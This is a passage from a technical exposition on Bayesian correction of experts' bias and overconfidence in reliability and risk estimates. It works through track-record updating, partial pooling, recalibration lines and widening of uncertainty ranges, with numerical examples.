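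The model also includes dependence between experts, which limits how much a larger panel helps, as in the table above. Its term for systematic bias can matter more than either kind of dependence, because small errors in estimated strength cause large errors in failure probability. For example, a component with an estimated median strength of 2 g (twice the acceleration of gravity) and a β of 0.4 has a 1.1% chance of failing at 0.8 g. If the experts overstated the median by 25%, the true median is 1.6 g and the chance is 4.2%.

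*On the use of quantitative judgment in risk assessment*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, used the same approach to derive fragility curves for a reactor component from several experts' percentile estimates. The thesis also showed that existing rules for combining opinions are special cases of the Bayesian method. For example, the geometric mean is correct if the experts have equal σ, independent errors and no bias, and the prior is flat. Analysts who use the geometric mean without a model are implicitly making these assumptions.

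The main practical difficulty is the number of correlations. Ten experts who each give three percentiles produce 30 errors, which have 435 pairwise correlations, too many for an analyst to judge one by one.

### Models with expert and group effects

Hierarchical models replace the long list of correlations with a few variances. They divide an expert's log error into a part common to the whole panel, a part common to her group, a part that is her own habit and a part that is scatter on the question at hand. If these parts have variances s², γ², κ² and σ², and n experts belong to G groups of equal size, the variance of their average error is

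v = s² + γ²/G + (κ² + σ²)/n

Two experts in the same group are more correlated because they share two of the four parts. Adding members to existing groups reduces only the last term, while adding groups also reduces γ²/G.

Suppose eight of ten engineers base their estimates on a manufacturer's tests and the other two use maintenance records. The corrected estimates have a geometric mean of 0.001 among the eight and 0.004 among the two. Let γ² and κ² + σ² both equal 0.5, and leave out any bias common to all ten. The equal-weight geometric mean of the ten estimates is 0.0013. The hierarchical model gives the eight a combined weight of 57% instead of 80%, and its median is 0.0018. The larger group still gets more weight, but only because averaging eight estimates removes more individual scatter than averaging two.

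Wilson and colleagues form such groups by putting together experts whose reasoning is similar at the end of a probabilistic Delphi exercise. In this method, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, and revise their answers over two or three rounds. The model assumes that experts' medians are normally distributed around their group's average, and that the group averages are normally distributed around an overall value. It treats the distances from each median to the upper and lower percentiles separately, so the combined distribution can be lopsided. It also treats the variances as uncertain, so wide disagreement among experts can increase them, which the fixed-σ formula didn't allow.

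Wilson and colleagues applied the model to eleven experts' judgments of erosion in embankment dams, and applied a version for single events to pump failure during a flash flood. The model also did well on the Delft panels. But two or three groups provide little information about the variance between groups, so the result depends on the analyst's prior for that variance.

The model also has no equivalent of s². It uses the overall value around which the groups vary as the median of the final distribution, so if all the groups err in the same direction, the median will be off in that direction too. Wilson and colleagues designed the method to work without calibration questions, which are hard to write and take up experts' time. This makes the method easier to use, but the calculation then includes no outcomes that could reveal a shared bias.

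Other hierarchical models do use known outcomes. Shirazi treats each expert's error parameters as a draw from a population of experts, so for an expert with no track record, the analyst can start from the population's bias. His likelihood assumes that the experts err independently. Hartley and French's 2021 model groups experts and also recalibrates their estimates using known answers. It gave similar medians to Cooke's performance weights but wider ranges.

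A single b per expert may also be too simple. An engineer might overstate very small failure rates and understate large ones, so that her average bias is near 1 even though most of her estimates are wrong. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, replace b with a smooth curve that depends on the true value. In their case study, biases varied with the true value, and correcting for them improved the estimates. However, the analyst needs more past outcomes to estimate a curve than a single number.

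### Human error probabilities

Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that, for example, control room operators will miss an alarm or skip a step. Experts may disagree here without being wrong, because one may picture an experienced crew and another a tired one, and the two crews have different error probabilities. If the analyst treats all the disagreement as scatter, dividing by n will remove real variation between crews. *A Bayesian approach to treat expert-elicited probabilities in human reliability analysis* (Podofillini and Dang, 2013) therefore separates variation in the error probability from variation among the experts.

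*Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis*, published in December 2025, adds a theoretical foundation for modeling the elicitation of these probabilities.

*A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2023) combines expert estimates with observations from control room simulators. Unlike further opinions, simulator results can reveal a bias that all the experts share. But operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may catch errors that they would miss on an ordinary night shift. Experts whose estimates match the simulator results could therefore still underestimate the error rate in a working plant.

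## Learning bias and dispersion from known outcomes

A track record lets the analyst estimate b and σ instead of guessing them. Each past estimate with a known outcome gives one log error. Under the lognormal model, these errors are draws from a normal distribution with mean ln b and variance σ², so the analyst needs to estimate that mean and variance from a small sample. The formulas below come from *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007).

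### The algorithm

The analyst starts with a normal-inverse-gamma joint prior for μ = ln b and the variance σ². Under this prior, σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀. Given σ², μ has a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ²/κ₀. The posterior has the same form, so updating changes only the four parameters μ₀, κ₀, α₀ and β₀.

The analyst's initial guess at the average log error is μ₀, which carries as much weight as κ₀ past outcomes. The initial guess at σ² is β₀/α₀, which carries as much weight as 2α₀ outcomes.

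1. Pair each of the n past estimates, xᵢ*, with its outcome, xᵢ. Include every estimate whose outcome is known, since a record made up of memorable failures will exaggerate the bias.
2. Compute the log errors, eᵢ = ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ), and their average, ē.
3. Update the four settings:

   κₙ = κ₀ + n

   μₙ = (κ₀μ₀ + nē) / κₙ

   αₙ = α₀ + n/2

   βₙ = β₀ + ½ Σ(eᵢ − ē)² + κ₀n(ē − μ₀)² / (2κₙ)

4. Predict the next log error. It has a Student-t distribution with 2αₙ degrees of freedom, center μₙ and squared scale βₙ(κₙ + 1)/(αₙκₙ).
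5. Subtract the predicted error from the logarithm of the new estimate. If the analyst's prior for ln x is flat, the result is the posterior for ln x.

The formula for βₙ adds up the prior guess, the scatter of the errors around their own average, and a term that grows with the distance between this average and μ₀. In step 4, the factor (κₙ + 1)/κₙ equals 1 + 1/κₙ, where the 1 accounts for the scatter of the next estimate and the 1/κₙ for the remaining uncertainty about b. The prediction is a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, because σ is also uncertain.

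### Five outcomes

Suppose an engineer has estimated five failure rates that are now known, and her estimates were 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.25 times the true values. The analyst chooses μ₀ = 0, κ₀ = 1, α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 2. This prior centers the bias on zero with the weight of only one outcome, and puts σ² at about 1 with the weight of four outcomes.

- The log errors are −1.61, −0.69, −0.92, 0 and −1.39. Their average is −0.92, and their squared deviations from it add up to 1.59.
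- The updated settings are κₙ = 6, μₙ = −4.61/6 = −0.77, αₙ = 4.5 and βₙ = 2 + 0.80 + 0.35 = 3.15.
- The learned bias factor is e^(−0.77), or 0.46. The raw average would have given 0.40, but the imaginary outcome with no error pulls the figure towards 1.
- The next log error has a Student-t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 3.15 × 7/(4.5 × 6) = 0.82, so the scale is 0.90.
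- Five per cent of this distribution lies more than 1.83 scales above the center, which makes the error factor e^(1.83 × 0.90), or 5.2.

The engineer now estimates that another pump fails 0.001 times per demand. Dividing by 0.46 gives a median of 0.0022, and dividing and multiplying the median by 5.2 gives a 90% range of about 0.0004 to 0.011.

This posterior is a Student-t distribution on the log scale, and its tails are so heavy that the mean of x is infinite. Capping the failure probability at 1 makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the cap. An analyst who needs a mean for a PRA should use a proper prior for the pump instead of a flat one. With the vague prior from the earlier pump example (median 0.01 and τ = 2), the posterior has a median of 0.0028, a 90% range from 0.0007 to 0.013 and a mean of 0.0045.

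### Twenty outcomes

The next example extends the engineer's record to 20 outcomes with the same average and spread, as if each of the five ratios had occurred four times. The last row of the table shows the values the results would approach if the record kept growing this way.

| Outcomes | Learned b, with 90% range | Corrected median | 90% range for the pump | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
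| 0 | 1 (0.12 to 8.4) | 0.0010 | 0.00005 to 0.020 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.46 (0.25 to 0.87) | 0.0022 | 0.0004 to 0.011 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.42 (0.32 to 0.54) | 0.0024 | 0.0007 to 0.0079 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 to 0.0064 | 2.5 |

As outcomes accumulate, the range for b keeps narrowing, but the range for the pump narrows no further than an error factor of 2.5. That limit comes from the scatter in the engineer's own estimates, which more data about her past estimates cannot remove from her next one. Even with only five outcomes, uncertainty about b accounts for just a seventh of the squared scale of the pump's range.

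Most of the improvement between five and 20 outcomes comes from a better estimate of σ. The prior guess for σ² was 1, while the engineer's actual errors have a variance of only about 0.3 to 0.4, and five outcomes are too few to outweigh that guess. With β₀ set to 0.5 instead of 2, the range after five outcomes would already have been 0.00065 to 0.0071. Murphy warns that the plausible values of a mean and variance can stay widely spread even with a moderate amount of data. An analyst with a short record should therefore report the result for several values of β₀.

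A long record helps more when the engineer estimates many nodes, because the same uncertainty about b affects every estimate. If the PRA multiplies six of her estimates, that uncertainty contributes as much as her scatter to the variance of the product's log error when her record has five outcomes, and less than a third as much when it has 20.

### Whether the new question resembles the old ones

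The algorithm assumes that the next error comes from the same distribution as the past ones. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) makes this assumption explicit for studies of cause and effect. Observational studies can be precise and still biased, and adding more of them doesn't help if their average bias is unknown. The paper adds calibration studies, in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any effect they find is bias plus noise. It proves that these studies improve the final estimate. Their biases must come from the same population as the biases of the original studies, but the two sets of studies need not match one by one.

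*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) identifies this last condition as the deeper assumption. The paper considers it defensible when the calibration studies and the new studies use the same database, but otherwise the two sets of studies may differ in ways that violate it.

The same doubt applies to an engineer's record. If her five outcomes all concern pumps and the new question is about control software, her bias may be different. The transfer error is the difference between her bias on the track record and her bias on the new question. If the analyst expects it to average zero on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.7, its variance of 0.49 must be added to the variance of the prediction. With 20 outcomes, the error factor then rises from 3.3 to about 5.3, which cancels all the improvement since the fifth outcome. A longer record on pumps can't reduce this part of the uncertainty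 or show how large the transfer error is.

### Three layouts of the data

Data on past errors can be organized in different ways. Droguett (1999), in *Methodology for the Treatment of Model Uncertainty*, used records from computer models of fires, whose predictions can be paired with measurements from test fires. Shirazi applies Droguett and Mosleh's methods to human experts and distinguishes three kinds of pooled data.

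In a homogeneous pool, many estimates concern one quantity, such as ten engineers' estimates of the same valve's failure rate. Shirazi treats the ratio of each estimate to the true value as a draw from a single lognormal distribution and uses Bayes' theorem to infer that distribution's median and spread.

A nonhomogeneous pool has one estimate for each of many quantities, like the engineer's five failure rates. Each error has its own parameters, θ, because some quantities may be easier to estimate than others, or the bias may differ between them. The values of θ come from a population distribution, g(θ | φ), and the analyst learns its parameters, φ.

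Shirazi added the hybrid pool, in which several quantities each have one or more estimates. Let Eᵢₖ be the error of the ith estimate of quantity k. The probability of the whole record is

p(E | φ) = Πₖ ∫ [Πᵢ p(Eᵢₖ | θ)] g(θ | φ) dθ

The product inside the brackets covers the estimates of one quantity, which share the same θ. The integral averages over the possible values of θ, and the product outside the brackets covers the quantities. If each quantity has only one estimate, the formula reduces to the nonhomogeneous case. If g is a single spike, θ never varies and all the errors come from one distribution, as in the homogeneous case.

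The layout of a record matters because everyone who answers the same question can err in the same direction. Each log error is the sum of an average bias, ln b; a part shared by all estimates of the same quantity, with variance η²; and individual scatter, with variance σ². The analyst wants to estimate b for use on a new quantity. The table compares three records of 20 errors each, with η² = σ² = 0.5.

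| Layout | Record | Learned b may be off by a factor of (90%) | What the record reveals about the variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 20 estimates of 1 quantity | 3.3 | σ² only |
| Hybrid | 5 estimates of each of 4 quantities | 1.9 | η² and σ² separately |
| Nonhomogeneous | 1 estimate of each of 20 quantities | 1.4 | only their sum |

The analyst learns a lot about one valve from twenty opinions about it, but little about the next valve. An analyst who looked only at the scatter among those opinions would wrongly think that b was known to within a factor of 1.3. Twenty different quantities give the best estimate of b, and the analyst needs only the sum of the variances σ² and η² to correct one expert's answer. But to correct a panel's average, the analyst must know each variance separately, because averaging over the panel reduces σ² but leaves η² unchanged. Only the hybrid record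 lets the analyst estimate them separately without relying on the prior.

Shirazi's worked example of a homogeneous pool fits the hybrid layout better, because its 21 estimates of benzene concentration cover three different true concentrations, with seven estimates each. The mislabeling does little harm here, because the average log errors for the three concentrations differ by no more than the scatter among individual estimates would produce.

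### Experts with short records

Many experts have made only one or two estimates with known outcomes, and some have made none. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, point out that an expert's past errors can't be used for correction when no past estimates have known true values. The analyst can still make a partial correction using the past errors of the expert's colleagues.

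Reliability engineers already did this with machines, using population variability analysis to study how reliability varies among similar systems. The resulting distribution serves as a prior for a system with little history of its own. *The combined use of data and expert estimates in population variability analysis* (Droguett, Groen and Mosleh, 2004) extended the method to include expert estimates.

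For experts, suppose that the values of ln b in a profession have mean M and variance ω². An expert with n outcomes and an average log error of ē then has an estimated ln b of

w · ē + (1 − w) · M, with w = n / (n + σ²/ω²)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. It is a compromise between estimating each expert's bias separately (w = 1) and giving all experts the same bias (w = 0). The formula is the same as the update for μₙ above, with μ₀ = M and κ₀ = σ²/ω². The analyst can therefore use colleagues' records to set μ₀ and κ₀ instead of guessing them.

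Let the profession's typical b be 0.61 (M = −0.5), with ω² = 0.25 and σ² = 0.5. The ratio σ²/ω² is 2, so the profession's typical value gets as much weight as two of an engineer's own outcomes. Each engineer in the table has a record with an average b of 0.40.

| Outcomes on record | Weight on the expert's own record | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
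| 5 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Another engineer with two outcomes has an average b of 2, which suggests that she overstates failure rates. Partial pooling lowers this estimate to 1.1, so the analyst would hardly change her figures. This is reasonable because the average of two errors varies by chance about as much as the engineers' true biases differ.

The analyst also has to learn M, ω² and σ², and ω² is hard to learn from a few experts, however long their records are. If the analyst sets ω² too low, an unusual expert will get her colleagues' correction instead of her own.

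Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, compared separate and pooled estimates of error for seven space debris experts, who had estimated how many radar-tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. For Expert 3, the model without pooling estimated b at about 2.4, so the expert's typical estimate was more than twice the true number. When this expert gave a median of 712 for the following year, that model corrected it to 335 and the pooled model to 374. Pooling also narrowed the distributions of the expert's error parameters. For a new expert with no record, the pooled model estimated b at about 1.3, but with a 38% chance that the expert would underestimate.

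Clemen and Lichtendahl published all 26 of Expert 3's medians and outcomes, which show how a single b can mislead. Eleven of the medians were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and another eleven were at least 2.5 times too high. Only two lay between 1.5 and 2.5 times the truth, the region around the learned bias. The true numbers jumped between 12 and 823 from year to year, while the expert's medians rose smoothly from 242 to 680. As a result, Clemen and Lichtendahl's distribution for the bias has two peaks. An analyst should plot the log errors before fitting a normal distribution to them, because here the average correction would worsen many good estimates without fixing most of the bad ones.

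Grouping experts is another way to use sparse records. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) sorts experts by a trait such as self-reported expertise and gives each group one bias term that stays the same across questions. This needs fewer outcomes per expert but ignores differences within a group. Albert, Donnet and colleagues (2010), in *Combining expert opinions in prior elicitation*, let experts vary within schools of thought, much as Wilson and colleagues do with their groups. Their data are also opinions without outcomes, so to correct a bias that the schools share, the analyst would have to apply the structure to log errors.

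### Outcomes that are themselves uncertain

The algorithm treats each outcome as exact, but an observed failure rate is itself an estimate. Suppose a pump has failed k times in an exposure T, such as the number of hours in service. For a true rate x, the count has a Poisson distribution with mean xT, and the likelihood is proportional to x^k e^(−xT). The observed rate, k/T, differs from the true rate by chance, and the variance of its logarithm is roughly 1/k. The observed log errors then have a variance of

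σ² + 1/k

An analyst who ignores the second term will mistake chance variation in pump failures for expert error. If each of the five outcomes in the worked example were based on four failures, chance would contribute 0.25 to the observed variance of 0.40, and the engineer's σ would be about 0.4 instead of 0.6. Subtracting the chance variance is crude with so few outcomes, and could give a negative result in another sample. A Bayesian model avoids negative variances by estimating σ² and the true rates together.

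The same formula gives the weight for each outcome in the record. If σ² is 0.5, an outcome based on 20 failures gets a weight of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8, and an outcome based on one failure gets 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67. The first counts 2.7 times as much as the second, rather than 20 times, because the expert's scatter adds the same 0.5 to both variances. The 1/k rule is rough for small counts. With a flat prior for ln x, the exact variance after one failure is 1.6 instead of 1.

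The rule can't be used for a component that hasn't failed, since neither 1/k nor ln(k/T) is defined for k = 0. Leaving such components out would bias the record. Suppose an expert is always exactly right, and her estimates are checked on many components that should each fail once, on average, during the observation period. About 37% of them will not fail. An analyst who drops these will find an average b of 0.70 among the rest and conclude that she understates failure rates.

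The Poisson likelihood handles zeros without difficulty. For an estimate x*, the probability of observing k failures is

p(k | x*, b, σ) = ∫ Poisson(k | xT) · Lognormal(x | x*/b, σ) dx

where the lognormal has median x*/b and log standard deviation σ. The analyst multiplies these terms over all the components and updates b and σ numerically, because the closed formulas no longer apply. Suppose the expert gave a rate of 0.001 and the pump survived 1,000 demands. Ignoring her scatter, this result has a probability of 0.37 if her b is 1, 0.007 if it is 0.2 and 0.90 if it is 10. A run without failures is therefore good evidence against a large understatement, but it can't distinguish a correct estimate from a large overstatement.

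McGrattan and Toman (2011), in *Quantifying Model Error*, note that the difference between a fire model's prediction and a measurement combines the model's error with the experiment's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is known, a fairly simple Bayesian calculation can estimate the model's error.

These methods only deal with random errors in the outcomes. If a maintenance database misses half of all failures, every observed rate will be half the true one, and the engineer with a learned b of 0.46 will appear to have a b of about 0.9. The analyst will then leave the engineer's estimates almost unchanged, and a larger database with the same flaw will only make the analyst more confident.

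### Bias that depends on the size of the quantity

The simplest model of a bias that varies with the true value is a straight line:

ln x* = a + c · ln x + ε

If c is 1, the bias is constant and a equals ln b. If c is less than 1, the expert's answers are bunched more closely than the true values. An expert with a c of 0.5 who is right about rates of 10⁻³ will typically state 10⁻⁴ when the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The analyst can reverse this compression, but doing so increases the standard deviation of the corrected log from σ to σ/c. With a c of 0.5, a σ of 0.5 becomes 1, and the error factor rises from 2.3 to 5.2. If c is 0, the answers contain no information about the true rate.

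*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits a line in the opposite direction. It corrects language models that grade texts, using texts that humans have also graded. For each model and grading scheme, it predicts the human score from the model's score with an offset, a slope and a residual spread. The priors weakly favor an offset of 0 and a slope of 1, which would mean no correction. Predicting the truth from the estimate avoids dividing by c, but it makes the correction depend on the mix of true values in the record. If the pumps in an engineer's record mostly had rates near 10⁻³, such a line would pull her estimate for a much safer pump towards 10⁻³.

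A Gaussian process lets the analyst model the bias as a smooth curve without choosing its form in advance. It is a prior over curves in which the biases at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The correlation between the biases at two points falls with the distance d between them, for example as e^(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the curve can change. Each known outcome therefore affects the estimated bias mainly at nearby points.

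For failure rates, d is measured on the log scale and ℓ is a factor of ten. Suppose the bias has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and σ² is 0.5. The engineer's record contains one outcome, a true rate of 10⁻³ that she understated with a log error of −1.

| True rate | Learned b | Error factor of her next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.51 | 4.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.78 | 7.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 | 7.5 |

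The constant-bias model would use 0.51 in every row. The Gaussian process barely corrects estimates a hundred times lower than those in the track record, and leaves a wide range around them. This better reflects the analyst's uncertainty when there is no reason to think the bias stays the same. But it also means the method helps least with very rare failures, which seldom appear in a track record.

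Perälä and colleagues built such curves for six fisheries experts, who judged the size of 20 fish stocks as a fraction of their size before fishing. An earlier analysis of these judgments found that the experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones. In the hierarchical version of the model, each expert's curve varies around a curve for experts with similar experience, which partially pools information among those experts. Most outcomes in this record are uncertain too, because the "true" sizes of 18 stocks came from detailed assessment models. Only the two simulated stocks had exactly known sizes.

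Because the quantity lies between 0 and 1, the prior for the curve must be chosen carefully near those limits. Perälä and colleagues tried one prior that favours answers drifting towards the middle, one that favours little bias anywhere and one that makes every answer equally likely before the analyst sees any data. In simulations with a large bias, the prior favouring little bias performed worst.

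Correcting an answer is harder with a curve, because the bias depends on the true value, which the analyst doesn't know. More than one true value may fit the expert's answer, and the analyst has to consider them all. In a simulated example, a single bad estimate pulled the fitted curve down near 0.5. When the expert later answered 0.35, the posterior had two peaks, a higher one near the true value and a lower one far from it. Perälä and colleagues therefore added a random term for each combination of expert and stock, which allows for an occasional bad estimate without bending the whole curve. The added term also widens the posterior for every stock.

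## Correcting stated probabilities and uncertainty ranges

Besides rates, experts may give the probability of a single event, such as a pipe cracking before its next inspection, or a range that should contain an unknown quantity. The log-error method cannot correct a single-event probability, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome shows how probable it was.

Suppose the engineer gives the pipe a 10% chance of cracking, and 10% is exactly right. If the pipe cracks and the analyst takes the true value to be 1, the log error is −2.3, which looks like a large understatement. If the pipe survives and the analyst takes the true value to be 0, calculating the log error means dividing by zero. The analyst can only learn from a group of forecasts. Of a hundred events that the engineer puts at 10%, about ten should happen. Even then, the analyst can only check the average.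 If half of those events had no chance of happening and the other half had a 20% chance, her forecasts would look just as accurate, and no adjustment of the 10% could separate the two halves.

### The recalibration line

The usual correction works with the log odds of a probability, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a straight line:

logit p = a + c · logit q

Here q is the stated probability and p is the corrected one. The intercept, a, measures bias. It multiplies the odds by e^a, so for rare events it has the same effect as dividing the probability by a bias factor of e^(−a). The slope, c, measures confidence. It is below 1 for an overconfident expert, who states probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and above 1 for an underconfident expert.

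| Stated | Overconfident (a = 0, c = 0.5) | Underconfident (a = 0, c = 1.5) | States a third of the right odds (a = 1.1, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10% | 25% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 96% |

A stated 10% becomes 25% in both the second and last columns, so the analyst needs forecasts at several probability levels to distinguish overconfidence from bias. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) traces the formula to research from the 1990s on how people distort probabilities. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula Platt scaling.

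The analyst estimates a and c from past forecasts. The likelihood is the product of p for each event that happened and 1 − p for each event that didn't. Suppose the engineer gave 20% to 15 events, of which six happened, and 80% to another 15, of which nine happened. The best-fitting line has a = 0 and c = 0.29, which corrects a stated 80% to 60%.

With only thirty forecasts, a prior keeps the correction from fitting them too closely. If the prior for a is centered on 0 and the prior for c is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the most probable c is 0.45, and a stated 80% becomes 65%. With 300 forecasts and the same frequencies, the most probable c would be 0.31, so the prior would hardly matter.

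The prior is needed when a short record looks perfect. Suppose an expert gave three events a 20% probability and none happened, and gave three others 80% and all happened. Without the prior, the fit keeps improving as the slope c grows, and the best fit turns every 80% into 100%. With the prior, c is 1.3 and 80% becomes 86%.

An analyst may also check whether the expert needs correcting at all. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) compares a model that fixes a at 0 and c at 1 with a model that leaves both free. The comparison uses an approximate Bayes factor, which penalizes the free model for its two extra parameters. According to *BRcal* (2024), which describes software for the method, the approximation gives sensible results with as few as 30 forecasts. If the analyst starts from even odds that the engineer is calibrated, her 30 forecasts leave a 57% probability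 that she is, even though only 60% of her "80%" events happened. With 60 forecasts and the same frequencies, the probability falls to 10%.

The analyst should average the correction over all the plausible lines instead of using only the best one. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (2015) found that allowing for uncertainty about the line's parameters made weather and climate forecasts more reliable and skillful, especially when the training sample was small.

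### Lindley's coefficient and Kahn's model

The line also follows from a Bayesian model of the expert. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) describes a model from 2004 that builds on work by Lindley and French in the early 1980s. The model assumes that the expert's stated log odds, L, are normally distributed with mean μ₁ before events that happen and mean μ₀ before events that don't, with the same variance, σ², in both cases.

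Let L₀ be the log odds of the event before anyone consults the expert. Bayes' theorem adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to L₀. Because the two variances are equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a straight line in L:

corrected log odds = κ(L − h) + (1 − κ)L₀

with κ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ² and h = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 − L₀

The expert's bias in log odds is h. Lindley called κ the calibration coefficient. It measures how far the expert's forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, relative to how much the forecasts scatter (σ²). If κ is zero, the analyst should ignore the expert. Suppose an expert's log odds average +1 before events that happen and −1 before those that don't. If σ² is 2, κ is 1 and an unbiased expert's forecasts need no correction. If σ² is 4, κ is 0.5 and the analyst should move the forecasts halfway back to L₀.

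In the recalibration line, c is κ and a is (1 − κ)L₀ − κh, so the intercept depends on how common the events are. Suppose an unbiased but overconfident expert has a κ of 0.5 and a track record of events that happen half the time. An analyst who fits the line to that record will get a = 0 and c = 0.5. If the expert then gives 10% to a type of event that normally happens 1% of the time, the line raises the forecast to 25%, whereas Kahn's formula, with L₀ set to match the 1% base rate, lowers it to 3%. The fitted line corrects in the wrong direction because it pulls every forecast towards 50%, the base rate of the old questions.

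Kahn's model also covers panels. For n equally good experts whose forecasts have a correlation of ρ given the outcome, each expert gets a weight of κ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which discounts shared errors in the same way as the formula for failure rates. If two calibrated experts give 70% and 80% to an event with a prior probability of 50%, the model gives 76% when ρ is 0.95 and 90% when ρ is zero, compared with a simple average of 75%. Independent experts have different evidence for the same conclusion, so the combined forecast should be more extreme than either of theirs. For this reason, averages of many forecasts often need a c above 1 even when every forecaster is calibrated.

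### Rare events that do not happen

Many nodes in a risk model have probabilities of 1% or less, and a track record at that level contains very little information. Suppose an expert assigns a 1% probability to each of 50 independent events. The table shows how probable two possible records are if the true probability is lower than, equal to or higher than 1%.

| True probability of each event | None of the 50 happens | Exactly one happens |
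|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.34 |

If none of the 50 events happens, the record favors 1% over 3% by less than three to one, and it slightly favors 0.3% over 1%. An analyst who initially found the three values equally plausible would still assign a 13% probability to the expert understating the risk threefold. Each event that happens triples the odds of 3% against 1%, so a single event in 50 would leave those two values about equally well supported.

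The analyst needs about 147 forecast events, none of which happen, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that each event's probability is 1% rather than 3%. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the difference between the two probabilities. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 3 in 10,000 at the same odds takes about 15,000 events, which is more forecasts than any expert will make.

These numbers also assume that the events are independent. If all 50 depended on one cause and happened together or not at all, a clean record would have probability 0.99 under one hypothesis and 0.97 under the other, so the analyst would learn almost nothing from it.

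Fitting the line to more common events and extending it to rare ones doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a record of more common events gives c with a standard deviation of 0.2. At a stated probability of 50%, this uncertainty has no effect, because the log odds are zero. At 1%, the log odds are −4.6, so the corrected odds may be off by a factor of 4.5 in either direction (90% range). This range assumes that the expert judges rare and common events in the same way.

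### Stretching ranges

Ranges are easier to check than probabilities because the analyst eventually sees the true value. If an expert's 90% ranges are well calibrated, they should contain nine in ten of the true values. Cooke's method uses such counts to weight experts, but analysts can also use them to estimate how much to widen an expert's next range.

If only half of an expert's 90% ranges contained the truth, the ranges were too narrow. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the center and half within 0.674. The expert's ranges extend only 0.674 true standard deviations on each side, so the analyst must stretch them by 1.645/0.674, or 2.44 times. Failure rates are stretched on the log scale, so an error factor of 3 becomes 3^2.44, or about 15. A range from 0.0003 to 0.003 around a median of 0.001 becomes one from 0.00007 to 0.015.

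The number of ranges that contained the truth gives only a rough estimate of how much to widen them. If five of ten did, and the analyst had no prior view of the success rate, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 27% to 73%. The corresponding widening factor would be between 1.5 and nearly 5.

A count of the values inside a range also doesn't show how far outside it the others fell. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured these distances by comparing old measurements of physical quantities with later, much more precise ones. If the errors were normally distributed, about 5% would exceed two reported standard deviations, but in his three sets of nuclear and particle data, 15% to 30% did. About 5% exceeded four standard deviations, roughly 700 times as many as a normal distribution predicts. He found a similar pattern in repeated measurements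 of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio.

Shlyakhter explained the long tails by assuming that scientists understate their uncertainty by varying amounts. Let t be the true standard deviation divided by the reported one. In his model, t is at least 1, and its density is proportional to

e^(−(t−1)²/(2u²))

The inflation parameter, u, measures how widely t varies. If u is 0, every reported standard deviation is right and the errors are normal. If u is 1 or more, mixing many normal distributions of different widths gives tails that fall off exponentially, much more slowly than those of a single normal distribution. A u of about 1 fitted the measurements, so a 95% range has to extend 3.8 reported standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96.

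Population and energy projections were worse. Shlyakhter compared the United Nations' 1973 population projections for 1985 with the later figures for 114 countries, and American energy projections made in the 1980s with the outcomes for 1990. Both sets needed a u of about 3, which by his approximate formula means a 95% range would have to extend about eight standard deviations on each side. The forecasters had not said how much probability their high and low estimates enclosed, so he assumed 68%. A higher figure would have made them look more overconfident. He also left out errors of ten standard deviations or more, so the real tails were longer.

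Shlyakhter ruled out simply widening a normal distribution because it fitted the physical measurements so poorly. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) confirmed the long tails with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as a normal distribution implies.

The shape of the tails changes the correction even for a 90% range. For the expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth half the time, Shlyakhter's model gives a u of about 2.4, and the analyst must stretch the range 3.2 times, compared with 2.4 times under a normal distribution. An error factor of 3 then becomes more than 30 instead of 15.

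Shlyakhter applied one u to everyone in a field. Clemen and Lichtendahl's model estimates each expert's bias and how much to widen that expert's ranges, with separate multipliers for the distances below and above the median. For Expert 3, the space debris expert whose medians were often far too high, 18 of the 26 true numbers fell outside the 90% ranges. Clemen and Lichtendahl estimated that the distance below the corrected median should be about twice as large and the distance above it nearly eight times as large. For the following year, the expert's range was 572 to 865, and the corrected range was 2 to 1,490.

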